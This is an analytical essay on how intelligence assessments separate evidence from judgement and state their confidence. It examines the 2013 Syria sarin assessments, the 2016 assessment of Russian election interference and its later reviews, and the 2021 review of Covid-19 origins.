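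The passage on preparations does not consistently label inferences. It first presents as an assessment the claim that the regime's activities were "associated with" preparing a chemical attack. The next paragraph states without that label that a Syrian unit "prepared for a chemical weapons attack", including by using gas masks. If the sources reported only the use of masks, the unit's purpose was an inference, because soldiers also put on masks when they expect to be gassed.

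The sentence about the intercept was probably the most persuasive in the paper, but the public couldn't check it. The White House didn't give the official's words, the date or the translation. "Confirmed" implies that he knew what had happened, but he may have been repeating what others had told him. After the problem with the word "comrades" in the Tonkin intercept, a reader might reasonably ask whether the official used the word "chemical" at all.

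The White House also left out the main evidence against its account of the motive. The JIC had told its readers that the presence of UN inspectors made the timing of the attack puzzling, but the White House mentioned the inspectors only to say that the Syrian official was worried about them.

Officials loosened the labels further when they spoke to reporters that afternoon. The title of the accompanying map referred to areas "reportedly affected", but in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Syria* (2013), an official called them "the neighborhoods that were attacked by chemical weapons". Asked for solid evidence that Assad had ordered the attack, one official explained how tightly Assad controlled the programme. Another said that Assad was "the responsible party" whenever his regime used such weapons. That official held Assad accountable but did not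 say whether he had ordered the attack.

### Whose assessment it was

Critics noticed that this was a "Government Assessment" issued by the White House press office, not an NIE or other product of the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper. The difference matters because an NIE can include dissents, as the one on Iraq did. The White House paper recorded none, so readers could not tell whether there had been any. Another official publication, the American Institute in Taiwan's *The Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), blurred the distinction by calling the paper "a detailed intelligence assessment".

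In *Obama's Case for Syria Didn't Reflect Intel Consensus*, written for IPS, Gareth Porter argued that the government's assessment did not represent the agencies' agreed view. He noted that Clapper's name was missing and that Clapper's office had not posted the assessment on its website, as it had with earlier ones. He inferred that Clapper had refused to endorse the text. The American Conservative's *Quitting Over Syria* claimed that a significant number of analysts had threatened to resign, but this was not confirmed elsewhere.

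Officials had given a different account on the day of publication. One of them told reporters that every agency had taken part, that the drafters could trace each statement to the classified analysis, and that the Director had approved "our submission to this process". This account contradicts the idea that the White House went around the agencies, but the Director's approval of their submission may not have covered the final wording. Porter was right that the name was missing, but his explanation for it remains a guess.

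Common Dreams (2016) quotes the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg's account of Clapper interrupting President Obama's morning briefing to say that the intelligence on sarin was robust but not a "slam dunk", the phrase George Tenet had used about the case against Iraq. The White House gave the public a milder version of this warning. It explained that high confidence was the agencies' strongest position "short of confirmation", and that they were still trying to close gaps in their understanding, but it did not identify the gaps.

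### What the agencies knew beforehand

In *Whose sarin*, published in the London Review of Books in December 2013, the reporter Seymour Hersh disputed the claim about preparations. He wrote that on 22 August a State Department spokeswoman had been "unable to conclusively determine" that anyone had used chemical weapons. He inferred from the lack of immediate alarm that the agencies had no intelligence about Syrian intentions in the days before the attack.

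An official had already answered this on 30 August, when a reporter asked why Washington had not tried to prevent the attack. He said that some intelligence arrives almost at once and some has "built-in delay". Analysts might therefore not have understood a recording made on 19 August until after the 21st. This is enough to answer Hersh's inference, since slow processing would also explain the lack of alarm. But the White House encouraged that inference by writing that "we collected" the intelligence in the three days before the attack, which sounds as if analysts had been watching at the time. "We recognised these signs only afterwards" would have been clearer, if that is what happened.

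### Sarin, but no culprit

A UN team under the Swedish professor Åke Sellström had arrived in Damascus on 18 August to investigate earlier allegations. On 26 August the team spent two hours in Moadamiyah, west of the city, and a sniper fired on its convoy. On 28 and 29 August it spent a total of five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, to the east.

The inspectors' report, published by the United Nations (2013) on 16 September, gave "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets containing sarin had landed in all three places. The inspectors took blood from 34 survivors, and one laboratory found signs of sarin in 85 per cent of the samples and another in 91 per cent. They also collected 30 environmental samples, 13 of them from Moadamiyah. Neither laboratory found intact sarin in those 13, and they found related chemicals in only a few, so the case for sarin there depended mainly on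 the blood samples.

The opposition controlled access to the sites, and local doctors proposed patients for the inspectors to examine. The inspectors also warned that people were carrying suspected munitions and possibly manipulating evidence. This weakens conclusions about the rockets more than conclusions about sarin, because moving a piece of metal is much easier than faking sarin in the blood of about thirty people.

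*U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (Global Issues, 2013) explained that Sellström's team had no authority to decide who was responsible. Rice (2013) nevertheless welcomed the team's report on the day it was published, in *Statement by National Security Advisor Susan E. Rice on the UN's Report*, as further evidence of what her government had "already concluded", that the regime had used sarin. The inspectors had not identified a perpetrator, and on 30 August the White House had referred only to "a nerve agent". The pressure for air strikes had eased by the time the report was published, because two days earlier Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's stockpile.

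### How far the rockets flew

The inspectors could work out a direction of flight at only two of five impact sites. A 140-millimetre rocket in Moadamiyah had come from the north-east, on a bearing of 35 degrees from the crater. A 330-millimetre rocket in Ein Tarma had come from a little north of west, on a bearing of 285 degrees. The inspectors did not estimate how far either rocket had travelled. Outside analysts extended the two lines on a map until they crossed at a Republican Guard base, more than nine kilometres from each site. The Moadamiyah bearing was less reliable than it looks, because the rocket had apparently hit the corner of an apartment building on its way down, which could have changed its course.

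In January 2014 Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged this reconstruction. They calculated that the 330-millimetre rocket, whose bulky warhead held about 56 litres of liquid, could fly only about two kilometres, too short a distance to reach eastern Ghouta from the centre or even the eastern edge of the government-held area on the White House map. They concluded that American technical intelligence had been faulty. Eliot Higgins, a British blogger who studied the war's weapons through online videos, replied that government troops held positions within about two kilometres of the places hit.

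If both were right, the short range rules out the Republican Guard base as the launch site for the eastern rockets, but it does not rule out that Assad's army fired them. The White House had written only that the launches came from "regime controlled territory", without giving a distance or a type of rocket, so its statement could still be true under the new estimate. But its map suggested a launch from deep inside government territory, and the White House published no satellite data that readers could have used to correct that impression.

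### Which judgements held

Both governments were right that somebody had used a nerve agent. Their judgement that the regime was responsible has also held up well, though on less direct evidence. A separate UN commission of inquiry reported in February 2014 that the perpetrators probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile. Both governments had labelled the regime's responsibility as a judgement and properly marked the motive, which nobody has established, as uncertain.

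The supporting claims were weaker, and their confidence labels made this less clear. Day said the 14 earlier attacks were established with "the highest possible level of certainty". Governments sent the UN reports of twelve incidents dated before 21 August. The inspectors' final report is in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). They lacked sufficient or credible information on nine of the incidents and could draw no conclusion about a tenth. They found evidence of chemical weapons in the other two, one of which had hit soldiers as well as civilians in a government-controlled village. This doesn't prove the JIC wrong, because it had secret intelligence that the inspectors lacked, but outsiders could confirm very little of the claim it was most certain about.

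The same report describes signs that sarin had been used on a small scale against Syrian soldiers on 24 and 25 August, although the inspectors could not link the victims to the sites and did not say who was responsible. Hersh had also reported that American agencies believed the al-Nusra Front, a jihadist group, could make sarin. This evidence does not show that the opposition could have mounted an attack as large as the one on Ghouta, but it casts some doubt on the American judgement that "the opposition has not used chemical weapons", which carried no confidence level, and on the British "not possible".

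The death toll remains unsettled. The British figure was at least 350 and the American figure was 1,429, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. Human Rights Watch said only that hundreds had died, and the inspectors gave no total. The White House warned that its number was preliminary and would change. But such an exact figure looks like a count, and without an explanation of how officials had reached it, readers could not know whether it might be wrong by ten deaths or by a thousand.

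## The assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election

On 6 December 2016, four weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, President Obama told James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, to review everything the agencies knew about Russia's part in the campaign. Officials had been giving conflicting accounts in public and in private, and Obama wanted the agencies' best assessment. They finished the most highly classified version on 30 December and published an unclassified one a week later.

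Readers of this assessment could tell whether anyone disagreed with it, unlike readers of the White House paper on Syria. The CIA, the FBI and NSA all judged that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had "aspired" to help Trump win, but the CIA and FBI had high confidence in this and NSA had only moderate confidence.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* gives a detailed account of the drafting. John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, ordered the review in May 2025. The agency's Directorate of Analysis carried it out, drawing on material the CIA had given to congressional investigators, and did not coordinate the text with other agencies.

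### Twenty-four days

A paper of this kind can take months, but the CIA's main authors had to write their draft in under a week and then settle the text with the other agencies in under two days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | The CIA collects the information that later supports the judgement about helping Trump |
| 6 December | Obama orders the review |
| 9 December | Two newspapers report that the agencies have already concluded, with high confidence, that Russia intervened to help Trump |
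| 19 December | Analysts hold their only meeting to go through the draft line by line |
| 20 December | The draft enters formal review at the CIA; its authors first hear of the Steele dossier |
| 29 December | The CIA's deputy director for analysis warns against including the dossier |
| 30 December | Two senior CIA officials ask Brennan to remove the judgement about helping Trump; the final text bears this date |

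Most of the people at the meeting on 19 December saw the draft, and the sensitive reports behind it, for the first time that day or just before. Several said they felt "jammed". Mike Rogers, the director of NSA, told John Brennan, the director of the CIA, in writing that NSA's staff did not feel "fully comfortable" that they had studied the intelligence for long enough. The rest of the review fell in a holiday week, and officers had to carry paper copies between buildings.

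The CIA's reviewers thought these conditions led people to concentrate on precise wording and sourcing instead of the larger argument. The British dossier on Iraq had presented claims without their caveats. The 2016 assessment kept most of its labels despite the rush, but the analysts ran out of time to ask whether another explanation fitted the evidence.

The reviewers also questioned whether there was any need to hurry. The paper examined an election that was already over, and finishing it before Trump took office invited suspicion about the White House's motives. Obama had a reason to want an answer before he left office on 20 January, but the analysts could have had three more weeks and still met that deadline. Dan Hoffman, a former CIA operations officer, told NPR that analysts often work to fast deadlines (McLaughlin, 2025, *CIA reviews report on Russian interference in the 2016 U.S.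 presidential election*).

The National Intelligence Council, part of Clapper's office, normally runs joint assessments. Brennan had settled important parts of the process with the White House before the council was involved, and it did not see the final draft until a few hours before publication. Clapper's principal deputy complained that this would present the council with a "fait accompli". Brennan replied that the "big three" (the CIA, FBI and NSA) had every right to agree on language that would go into the final text verbatim.

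The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau took no part in the assessment. The State Department's analysts had been right to doubt the story about uranium from Niger in 2002, so their absence removed a source of dissent that had proved correct before. On the last working day before the meeting, Brennan told CIA staff that he, Clapper and the FBI director had a "strong consensus" on the "scope, nature, and intent" of the interference. The officers who drafted the paper consistently said that nobody had pressed them to reach a particular conclusion. The reviewers accepted this but thought Brennan's message could have discouraged debate.

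### One finding becomes two

In the first draft, a single finding covered three aims attributed to Putin: to undermine public faith in American democracy, to denigrate Hillary Clinton and so harm her possible presidency, and to help Trump win. Several high-quality sources supported the first two, and everyone at the meeting was comfortable giving both judgments high confidence. NSA and a few other participants would not give high confidence to the third, so the drafters moved it into a separate finding.

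Separating the third claim from the other two was good drafting. The first draft had given all three a single confidence level despite unequal evidence, so a reader would have supposed that the third was as well supported as the others. The CIA's reviewers wrote that the third claim, once separated, "struggled to stand on its own".

Apart from one secret report, the judgment that Russia wanted to help Trump rested on the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and on logic. Most of the analysts reasoned that in a race between two people, anything that hurt Clinton helped Trump. The reviewers called this plausible and sensible, but noted that it was an inference, not a fact drawn from several streams of reporting.

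The inference also rests on treating the leaks' effect as their purpose. Leaked emails that embarrassed Clinton would help Trump whatever Putin wanted. If Putin expected her to win and only hoped to weaken her in office, he had just as much reason to leak them. The leaks are therefore evidence of the second aim but only weak evidence of the third. If Russian officials and broadcasters promoted Trump as well as attacking Clinton, that could help to distinguish the two aims, but it would still be indirect evidence of what Putin intended.

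### A clause that five people read five ways

That left the secret report, the only one the authors emphasised in support of the third aim. The CIA collected the information in July 2016, and Brennan tightly restricted access to it, even within his agency. The authors had seen it because they were in the "Fusion Cell", a compartmented group he created that month to study Russian interference. The CIA did not issue it as a numbered report until the week of 19 December, and most of the other contributors first read it at the meeting.

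The American analysts saw the underlying report but had very little time to question it, whereas the British specialists on chemical weapons in 2002 never saw the report that overruled them. The agencies later shared the most secret version of the finished assessment with more than 200 officials, so it is hard to understand why so few analysts could read the underlying report during the drafting.

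Part of the report's text is now public. According to emptywheel's *Tulsi Gabbard and John Ratcliffe Reveal Putin “Was Counting on” a Trump*, a blog post critical of the officials who released the text, the report concerned Putin's decision to leak emails from the Democratic National Committee, which he made after coming to believe that Clinton was more likely to win. The dispute is about a clause stating that he "was counting on" a Trump victory. The source was well established but had this information secondhand, and the CIA could not find out what the source had meant.

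A senior CIA operations officer said of the "counting on" clause that "five people read it five ways". The phrase can mean that Putin expected a Trump victory or that he depended on one. Expecting it fits badly with a belief that Clinton was ahead. But Putin could have depended on a Trump victory, or badly wanted one, without ordering anyone to bring it about, and the agencies had judged that he aspired to *help*.

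The CIA's reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the report had represented the clause accurately and that the assessment's interpretation was the one most consistent with the original material. They did not dispute the report's quality or credibility. These findings are significant support for the assessment's interpretation, particularly because the director who ordered the review was hostile to the assessment. Still, the best reading of an ambiguous clause is a judgement, like the linguist's choices in the Sylvanian telephone call, and readers need to know that someone made it.

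*How Obama Admin Turned ‘Unverifiable’ Report Into Russiagate Dynamite* (Sperry, 2025) reports that the analysts acknowledged it was "not explicitly clear" how the information on Putin's plans had been obtained. The reviewers thought the analysts should have addressed this uncertainty more clearly, because so much depended on this one report. Republican staff on the House Intelligence Committee also complained, according to emptywheel, that the analysts did not mention the source's "anti-Trump bias". Under American sourcing rules, a source description should cover motive, so the complaint is fair if the bias was real.

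### High confidence or moderate

The NSA said it withheld high confidence because the source base was limited, no other intelligence corroborated the report, and an alternative judgement was possible. It eventually settled on moderate confidence.

The reviewers did not record why the CIA and FBI held high confidence, but some reasons can be inferred. The CIA's authors had known about the report for months and trusted it, whereas NSA's analysts had only just seen it. Most analysts also found the argument from a two-person race convincing. The judgement was originally part of a finding that the authors had marked "high", so the CIA and FBI only had to leave the level unchanged, while NSA had to argue for lowering it.

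The CIA's reviewers sided with NSA. An annex to the assessment explained that high confidence generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources, but the assessment emphasised a single source. The reviewers concluded that, in general, single-source judgements deserve lower confidence even when the source is credible. Butler's committee was less strict about single sources, but it had in mind a clear photograph. The evidence here was a second-hand report with an ambiguous clause, so high confidence was not justified by either standard.

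On 30 December the two leaders of the CIA mission centre responsible for Russia asked Brennan to drop the judgement. They told him it was weakly supported, that it was unnecessary because the other findings on Putin's intentions were strong, and that it would "open up a line of very politicized inquiry". They were right about the inquiry. But if most analysts believed that Putin wanted Trump to win, omitting the judgement would have withheld from the President something they thought was true. If all three agencies had expressed moderate confidence and added a sentence about the single report, he would have known both what they believed and how little evidence they had.

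The public version also gave no likelihood for the judgement, so readers could not tell whether the agencies considered it 60 or 95 per cent probable.

### What the authors left out, and what they put in

The confidence levels did not indicate that there was contrary evidence. The assessment cited part of a credible report to support the first two aims but omitted information in the same report that conflicted with the third. It also left out a small number of other credible reports. According to the CIA's reviewers, the omitted material suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

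The authors also presented no alternative scenarios, although NSA had cited the possibility of one. The NIC's officer for Russia said more time would have let them explore alternatives and contrary evidence more fully. Lack of time is a reasonable excuse for omitting the scenarios but a poor one for quoting only half of a report, because the authors already had the other half and could have summarised it in a sentence. The reviewers thought including it would have strengthened the paper by showing that the analysts had considered the contrary reporting and found the rest more compelling.

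The authors learned of the Steele dossier on 20 December, when the draft was already largely agreed. Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, had compiled it as opposition research, which is material gathered for use against a political opponent. FBI leaders would take part only if the dossier was included, and they pressed for references to it throughout the main text. The authors and several senior CIA managers objected that it did not meet even basic standards. The deputy director for analysis told Brennan that using it in any form would risk "the credibility of the entire paper". Brennan replied in writing that he believed the information warranted inclusion.

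The agency heads settled on a two-page summary of the dossier in an annex, with a disclaimer that the analysts had not used the material "to reach the analytic conclusions". But in the main text, the fourth supporting point under the judgement about helping Trump referred readers to that annex, so anyone who hadn't read the disclaimer would count the dossier as evidence. This is the paper's clearest failure to keep evidence and judgement apart. Haste doesn't explain it, because the agency heads argued about the dossier for more than a week.

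### The case for the assessment

The CIA's reviewers nevertheless thought most of the work was good. The assessment cited 173 reports from the CIA, NSA and FBI and 74 open sources. It frequently attributed information in the text, identified gaps in the intelligence and stated confidence levels clearly, more rigorously than most of the agencies' assessments. A note on sourcing described the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole and named the most important sources. The reviewers criticised only the one judgement in the analysis, called the overall assessment defensible, and warned against taking these problems as a sign of wider failings in the agencies' analysis.

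In the announcement, the CIA (2025) quoted Ratcliffe as blaming the former agency heads for creating "a politically charged environment". On social media, McLaughlin reported, he went further than his own reviewers, alleging that senior officials had manipulated intelligence and silenced dissent to "get Trump". The reviewers had described "healthy and protracted debate" about the judgement, and the published text had included NSA's dissent.

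### Two congressional committees

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had investigated the Iraq estimate, opened its own inquiry in January 2017 under a Republican chairman, Richard Burr. It published its review of the assessment in April 2020, as part of what the Daily Herald called an "exhaustive bipartisan probe". The committee saw no reason to dispute the agencies' conclusions. It considered the split between high and moderate confidence reasonable and openly debated, and analysts told it that they had faced no political pressure. It also concluded that the dossier had not supported any of the judgements. The CIA's reviewers later cast doubt on that last conclusion by pointing out that the main text referred to the dossier. Both may be partly right, since the dossier may have been cited as support without changing any analyst's mind.

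Republicans on the House committee took a much harsher view. According to the preface to the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025), Devin Nunes, then chairman, ordered the report in 2017, and the CIA later held it. Two majority staff members wrote the report, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Statement from Committee Spokesperson* (2025). They completed it in September 2020, and Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, released it on 23 July 2025.

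| Review | Who ordered it | View of the judgement that Putin "aspired" to help Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2020 | The committee, with both parties taking part | No reason to dispute it; the split in confidence was reasonable |
| House Intelligence Committee majority staff, 2020, released 2025 | Devin Nunes, Republican chairman | Unsupported; contrary intelligence suppressed |
| CIA Directorate of Analysis, 2025 | John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director | Plausible, but did not merit high confidence |

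The House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) says the staff spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources, reviewed more than a thousand documents and conducted 20 interviews, including one with the assessment's main author. The staff could verify every citation, and conceded that the endnotes were mostly extensive. But they could not search the agencies' raw reporting for themselves, and the FBI refused to let them interview its working-level analysts.

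In a passage Sperry quotes, the staff argued that the judgement rested on "one scant, unclear, and unverifiable fragment of a sentence", and they called the report containing it substandard. Fox News quoted their claim that the authors had suppressed intelligence that Putin preferred Clinton because she would be "a more vulnerable President". The staff also asked why Putin did not leak more damaging material about Clinton as the polls tightened if he wanted Trump to win. That is a good question, of the kind that considering an alternative scenario would have raised. However, Putin may have had nothing more damaging to leak, or he may have feared retaliation.

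The House staff and the CIA's reviewers both thought that the assessment relied too heavily on one unclear passage and omitted contrary reporting. They disagreed about the assessment's quality and about whether the omitted material showed a preference for Clinton or only ambivalence. On quality, the reviewers' opinion deserves more weight, because they had no obvious reason to flatter the assessment and Ratcliffe probably would not have objected to a harsher verdict. The disagreement about the omitted material is harder to resolve, because outsiders have seen only selections from it.

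Gabbard claimed far more than either. In a post quoted by the Washington Examiner (2025), she wrote that the Obama administration had manufactured an assessment "that they knew was false". Her office, ODNI, put the accusation in the headline of *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025). Weak sourcing and selective quotation do not establish that anybody knew the conclusion was wrong. The claim is an inference about several people's state of mind, but ODNI, which is responsible for the American rules on separating information from judgement, presented it as fact.

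Democrats mostly attacked the motives for the release. Warner (2025), in *Statement of Vice Chairman Warner on DNI Gabbard's Release*, called the House report partisan and said that publishing it endangered sensitive sources. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) called the releases an attempt to distract from the Jeffrey Epstein files and said the accusation of treason was baseless. Hoffman, who thought the CIA's review made some valid points, wondered why anyone had gone back over such an old paper. These objections are reasons to be cautious about the selection and timing of the documents, but they don't address the criticism of the high confidence level, which NSA had raised before the paper was finished.

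### Clearances and grand juries

On 19 August 2025 Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. Suspilne's *У Трампа звільнили топаналітика ЦРУ з питань Росії*, relaying The Economist, reported that they included a CIA officer with more than 20 years in intelligence who had coordinated work on the 2016 paper, and two other officials connected with the paper. Losing a clearance ends an intelligence career, and a former colleague described officers looking over their shoulders and wondering who would be next.

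The Justice Department has been investigating whether Brennan lied to the House Judiciary Committee in 2023 about the assessment. A second, broader inquiry in Florida concerns an alleged conspiracy by former intelligence and law enforcement officials to keep Trump from power. Brennan denies wrongdoing, and he sued to make the department preserve records that might show a vindictive prosecution. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in October 2026, calling his allegations "deeply concerning" but too speculative at that stage (KSAT, *Judge tosses ex-CIA head John Brennan's document preservation lawsuit*, 2026). He was still a target of the false-statements inquiry at the time, and prosecutors had postponed his appearance before the Florida grand jury.

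The Florida inquiry has been losing its prosecutors. The department sidelined the lead career prosecutor after she raised concerns about the strength of the evidence, according to CBS News' *Top DOJ official resigns amid questions surrounding "grand conspiracy" probe*. Joseph diGenova, who was brought in to run the case, left in September 2026, and the US attorney overseeing it resigned on 6 November. Later that month the department gave another prosecutor the part about the FBI's search of Trump's Florida home. It was unclear who was now in charge of the part about the 2016 assessment, according to CBS News' *Top federal prosecutor in L.A. tapped for DOJ probes into Mar-a-Lago raid*.

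By 19 November prosecutors had charged nobody with the alleged conspiracy. DiGenova told Reuters that it might be too late to prosecute the older conduct, according to *Trump ally Essayli to lead stalled probe into Trump documents case*. James Comey, who directed the FBI in 2016, has faced several criminal cases. IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Chief Vows 'We Will Not Back Down'* describes a charge of lying to Congress, which a judge dismissed in November 2025, and another over an Instagram post, but does not connect either with the assessment.

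### Joint assessments without the CIA

The CIA's reviewers had criticised Brennan for pushing the NIC aside. In the same year, under Ratcliffe, the CIA stopped co-authoring the NIC's assessments, according to two American officials quoted in a November 2026 Reuters report, which The Straits Times carried as *'Little lily pads'*. The NIC had relied heavily on the CIA for analysis of subjects such as Iran and Russia. It had also lost staff, and two people familiar with the matter said its production had slowed. Five current and former officials said none of its assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

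Both agencies dispute this account. A CIA spokeswoman said the agency "participates fully" in producing assessments through the council and in the President's Daily Brief. An official in the Director's office said output had stayed close to "historic trendlines". The CIA's statement is hard to compare with the officials' claim because an agency can participate by sharing intelligence and commenting on drafts without writing any of them. Reuters reported that the CIA had continued to share intelligence and work on some reports. In a version of the story in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, one intelligence official said the CIA had begun co-authoring some assessments again in recent months.

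According to Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*, the quarrel between the two agencies centered on a task force that Gabbard set up in April 2025. The CIA accused the task force of bypassing the normal rules on sharing and declassifying intelligence, while Gabbard's officials said the CIA was blocking its access. Reuters wrote in November that the infighting began when Gabbard's office revoked the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials. Gabbard left office in June 2026, and an acting director served until Jay Clayton succeeded her in August. One official told Reuters that Clayton values the council in a way Gabbard did not.

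Fear may also be affecting what analysts write. Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid assessments that contradict the White House, though the officials did not say on which subjects. Labels would not show readers this avoidance, just as the confidence levels of 2016 did not show them the half of a report that the authors had left out.

The CIA says it changed its procedures for election intelligence before the 2024 vote. It gave designated analysts across the agencies consistent access to compartmented reports and limited its director's role. But two people familiar with the matter and a former official told Reuters that in 2025 Gabbard's office stopped briefing Congress on election threats. In July 2026, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) told the acting director in a letter that the agencies were breaking the law by not delivering required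 reports on foreign threats to that year's midterms. Clayton has since resumed the briefings.

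## The 90-day review of the origins of Covid-19, 2021

On 26 May 2021 President Joe Biden gave the American intelligence agencies 90 days to bring him "closer to a definitive conclusion" about how the Covid-19 pandemic began. The agencies disagreed about the conclusion, whereas in the 2016 assessment the CIA, FBI and NSA had agreed on what Putin wanted and disagreed about how confident to be.

In *Statement by President Joe Biden on the Investigation into the Origins*, Biden (2021) said he had asked for a report in March and received it in May. Two agencies leaned towards human contact with an infected animal and one towards a laboratory accident, while most thought they had too little information to choose. Biden wanted the agencies to collect more information, bring in the national laboratories and list questions for China.

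Days before Biden ordered the review, the Wall Street Journal had reported undisclosed intelligence that three researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV) were ill enough in November 2019 to go to hospital, according to Axios' *Biden asks intelligence community to intensify investigation of COVID origins* (2021). An AP report in Fortune (2021) said Biden hoped to head off Republican complaints that he had not been tough enough. The day after the order, he promised to publish the result "unless there's something I'm unaware of", The Washington Times (2021) reported, so the drafters knew that the public would probably read some version of it.

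The 90 days ended on 24 August. ODNI released the key takeaways (ODNI, 2021) on 27 August and a much fuller declassified text on 29 October.

### Who concluded what

The agencies' positions on the first human infection have shifted twice in public since then.

| Most likely cause | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural exposure to an infected animal | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council (low confidence) | Four agencies and the council | Four agencies and the council |
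| Laboratory or research-related incident | FBI (moderate) | FBI and Energy Department | FBI (moderate), Energy Department (low) and CIA (low) |
| Undecided | Three agencies | CIA and one other | One agency, by subtraction |

ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) did not name the agencies. The FBI's position became public later, but the four agencies that favour natural exposure are still anonymous. The three undecided agencies had no single view because some of their analysts favoured an animal origin, some favoured a laboratory origin, and others thought the two equally likely.

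All the agencies considered both explanations plausible. They also agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon, that the outbreak probably began with a small exposure no later than November 2019, and that Chinese officials had not known about the virus beforehand. Most agencies judged with low confidence that the virus was not genetically engineered, but two thought the evidence was insufficient. No analysts believed that researchers had produced it by repeatedly passing a related virus through animals or cells, though some lacked the information to decide. That process would probably have taken years and required a more closely related starting virus than any now known.

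The review breaks the American rule against stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. It says that four agencies and the council assessed "with low confidence" that natural exposure "most likely" caused the first infection. "Most likely" is also not on the American probability scale. It only ranks one explanation above the other, so an analyst could use it for a probability of 51 per cent or 90 per cent. As in 2002, the front page omits a qualifier that appears in the body of the paper. The key takeaways state that Chinese officials "did not have foreknowledge" of the virus, whereas the body says they "probably did not".

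### Same reporting, different conclusions

ODNI attributed the agencies' disagreement largely to differences in how they weighed the intelligence, the scientific literature and the gaps in both. It presented the arguments for each explanation, so readers can see where analysts drew different inferences from the same facts.

| Shared information | Analysts favouring natural exposure | Analysts favouring a laboratory incident |
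|---|---|---|
| WIV seems not to have known of the virus before the outbreak | Strong reason to doubt an accident there | Researchers could have caught it without knowing |
| The first known cases were in Wuhan, but the closest known bat viruses come from Yunnan, far away | Trade and transport can carry a virus that far, as happened with the first SARS virus | WIV researchers brought samples from Yunnan to the city |
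| Both researchers and ordinary people handled animals that might carry such viruses | Hunters, farmers and merchants are far more numerous | Researchers' work was riskier, and their precautions were sometimes inadequate |
| Nobody has found an infected source animal, or the virus in WIV's earlier holdings | Finding the animal can take years, and sometimes nobody ever does | Researchers may never have sequenced the virus that infected them |

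The first row shows how much can depend on an assumption. If the virus came from a market or a farm, WIV would certainly have known nothing about it. If it came from an accident, the chance that WIV was unaware depends on how often such accidents go unnoticed. After learning that WIV was unaware, an analyst who thinks half of them go unnoticed should double the odds on natural exposure, while one who thinks nine in ten do should raise those odds by only about a ninth. Both would be reasoning correctly, and no report in the files could establish which figure is right.

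In the last row, similarly, each explanation requires something nobody has found, and each group of analysts had a reason why it might be missing. Analysts of Iraq's weapons had also explained away missing evidence, but readers in 2002 saw little of that reasoning.

The agencies' definition of a "laboratory-associated incident" includes an infection that a researcher picks up while collecting samples from wild animals, so a case can meet the definition even if the virus had never been inside a laboratory before it infected someone.

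The FBI's moderate confidence in a laboratory accident is the hardest position to understand from the declassified text, which does not explain why the FBI went higher than most other agencies. The arguments for an accident are about opportunity: risky work, poor precautions and a route from Yunnan to Wuhan. The agencies had no indication that WIV had worked with the virus or a close ancestor. Most of them did not go above low confidence because the available information did not distinguish between the explanations.

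### What would settle it

In June 2021 analysts from all the agencies spent two days on an analysis of competing hypotheses, marking whether individual reports were consistent with each of the two explanations. Most were consistent with both. The analysts judged that the reports inconsistent with one or the other were not credible. ODNI did not disclose which explanation the rejected reports contradicted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the analysts were equally strict with reports against each. The council then held a debate in which teams tried to strengthen the case for each explanation.

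After that, another three months of rereading would probably have achieved little. The deadline did lead more bodies to take a position. The number favouring natural exposure rose from two in May to five in August, but the published text identifies no new report that explains the change.

The agencies said they could give a more definitive answer if they learned the specific route by which an animal had infected a person, or obtained proof that a laboratory in Wuhan had been handling the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. A close ancestor would probably be more than 99 per cent similar to the virus, but the nearest known relative was about 96 per cent similar. Information about the earliest patients might also help, especially if it pointed to a place or an occupation.

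China holds most of this information. It had limited the World Health Organization's access to sites, and in July 2021 it rejected plans for a further study that would include laboratories. Even its full cooperation might not be enough, because farmers may have slaughtered the infected animals long before anyone thought to test them.

Also, not all the agencies were looking hard for evidence. Hart's newsletter *The Lab-Leak Memos*, which argues for a laboratory origin, quotes an October 2023 memo to the Director of National Intelligence about gaps in the evidence. For the first two gaps listed, the council had written "No specific action planned."

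### New evidence or new reasoning

In January 2023, the Energy Department went from being undecided to favoring a laboratory incident, with low confidence. The best public explanation comes from James Erdman, a CIA operations officer who had served on Tulsi Gabbard's task force, in sworn testimony that two Republican senators sent to the CIA's director (Paul and Johnson, 2026). Erdman said the department changed its view because of new information that surfaced in 2022. He did not describe that information, and he was a party to the task force's dispute with the CIA, so his account needs some caution.

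Congress set another 90-day deadline in March 2023, this time for declassifying information about WIV. ODNI missed it by five days (Mateus, 2023, *Official US intelligence report finds no evidence for laboratory origin of SARS-CoV-2*). ODNI (2023) released new details but did not assess which explanation was better, and it omitted the agencies' confidence levels. It wrote that the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident "for different reasons", but did not give those reasons. Two independent arguments would strengthen the conclusion, but the agencies' agreement would be much weaker evidence if each had rejected the other's argument.

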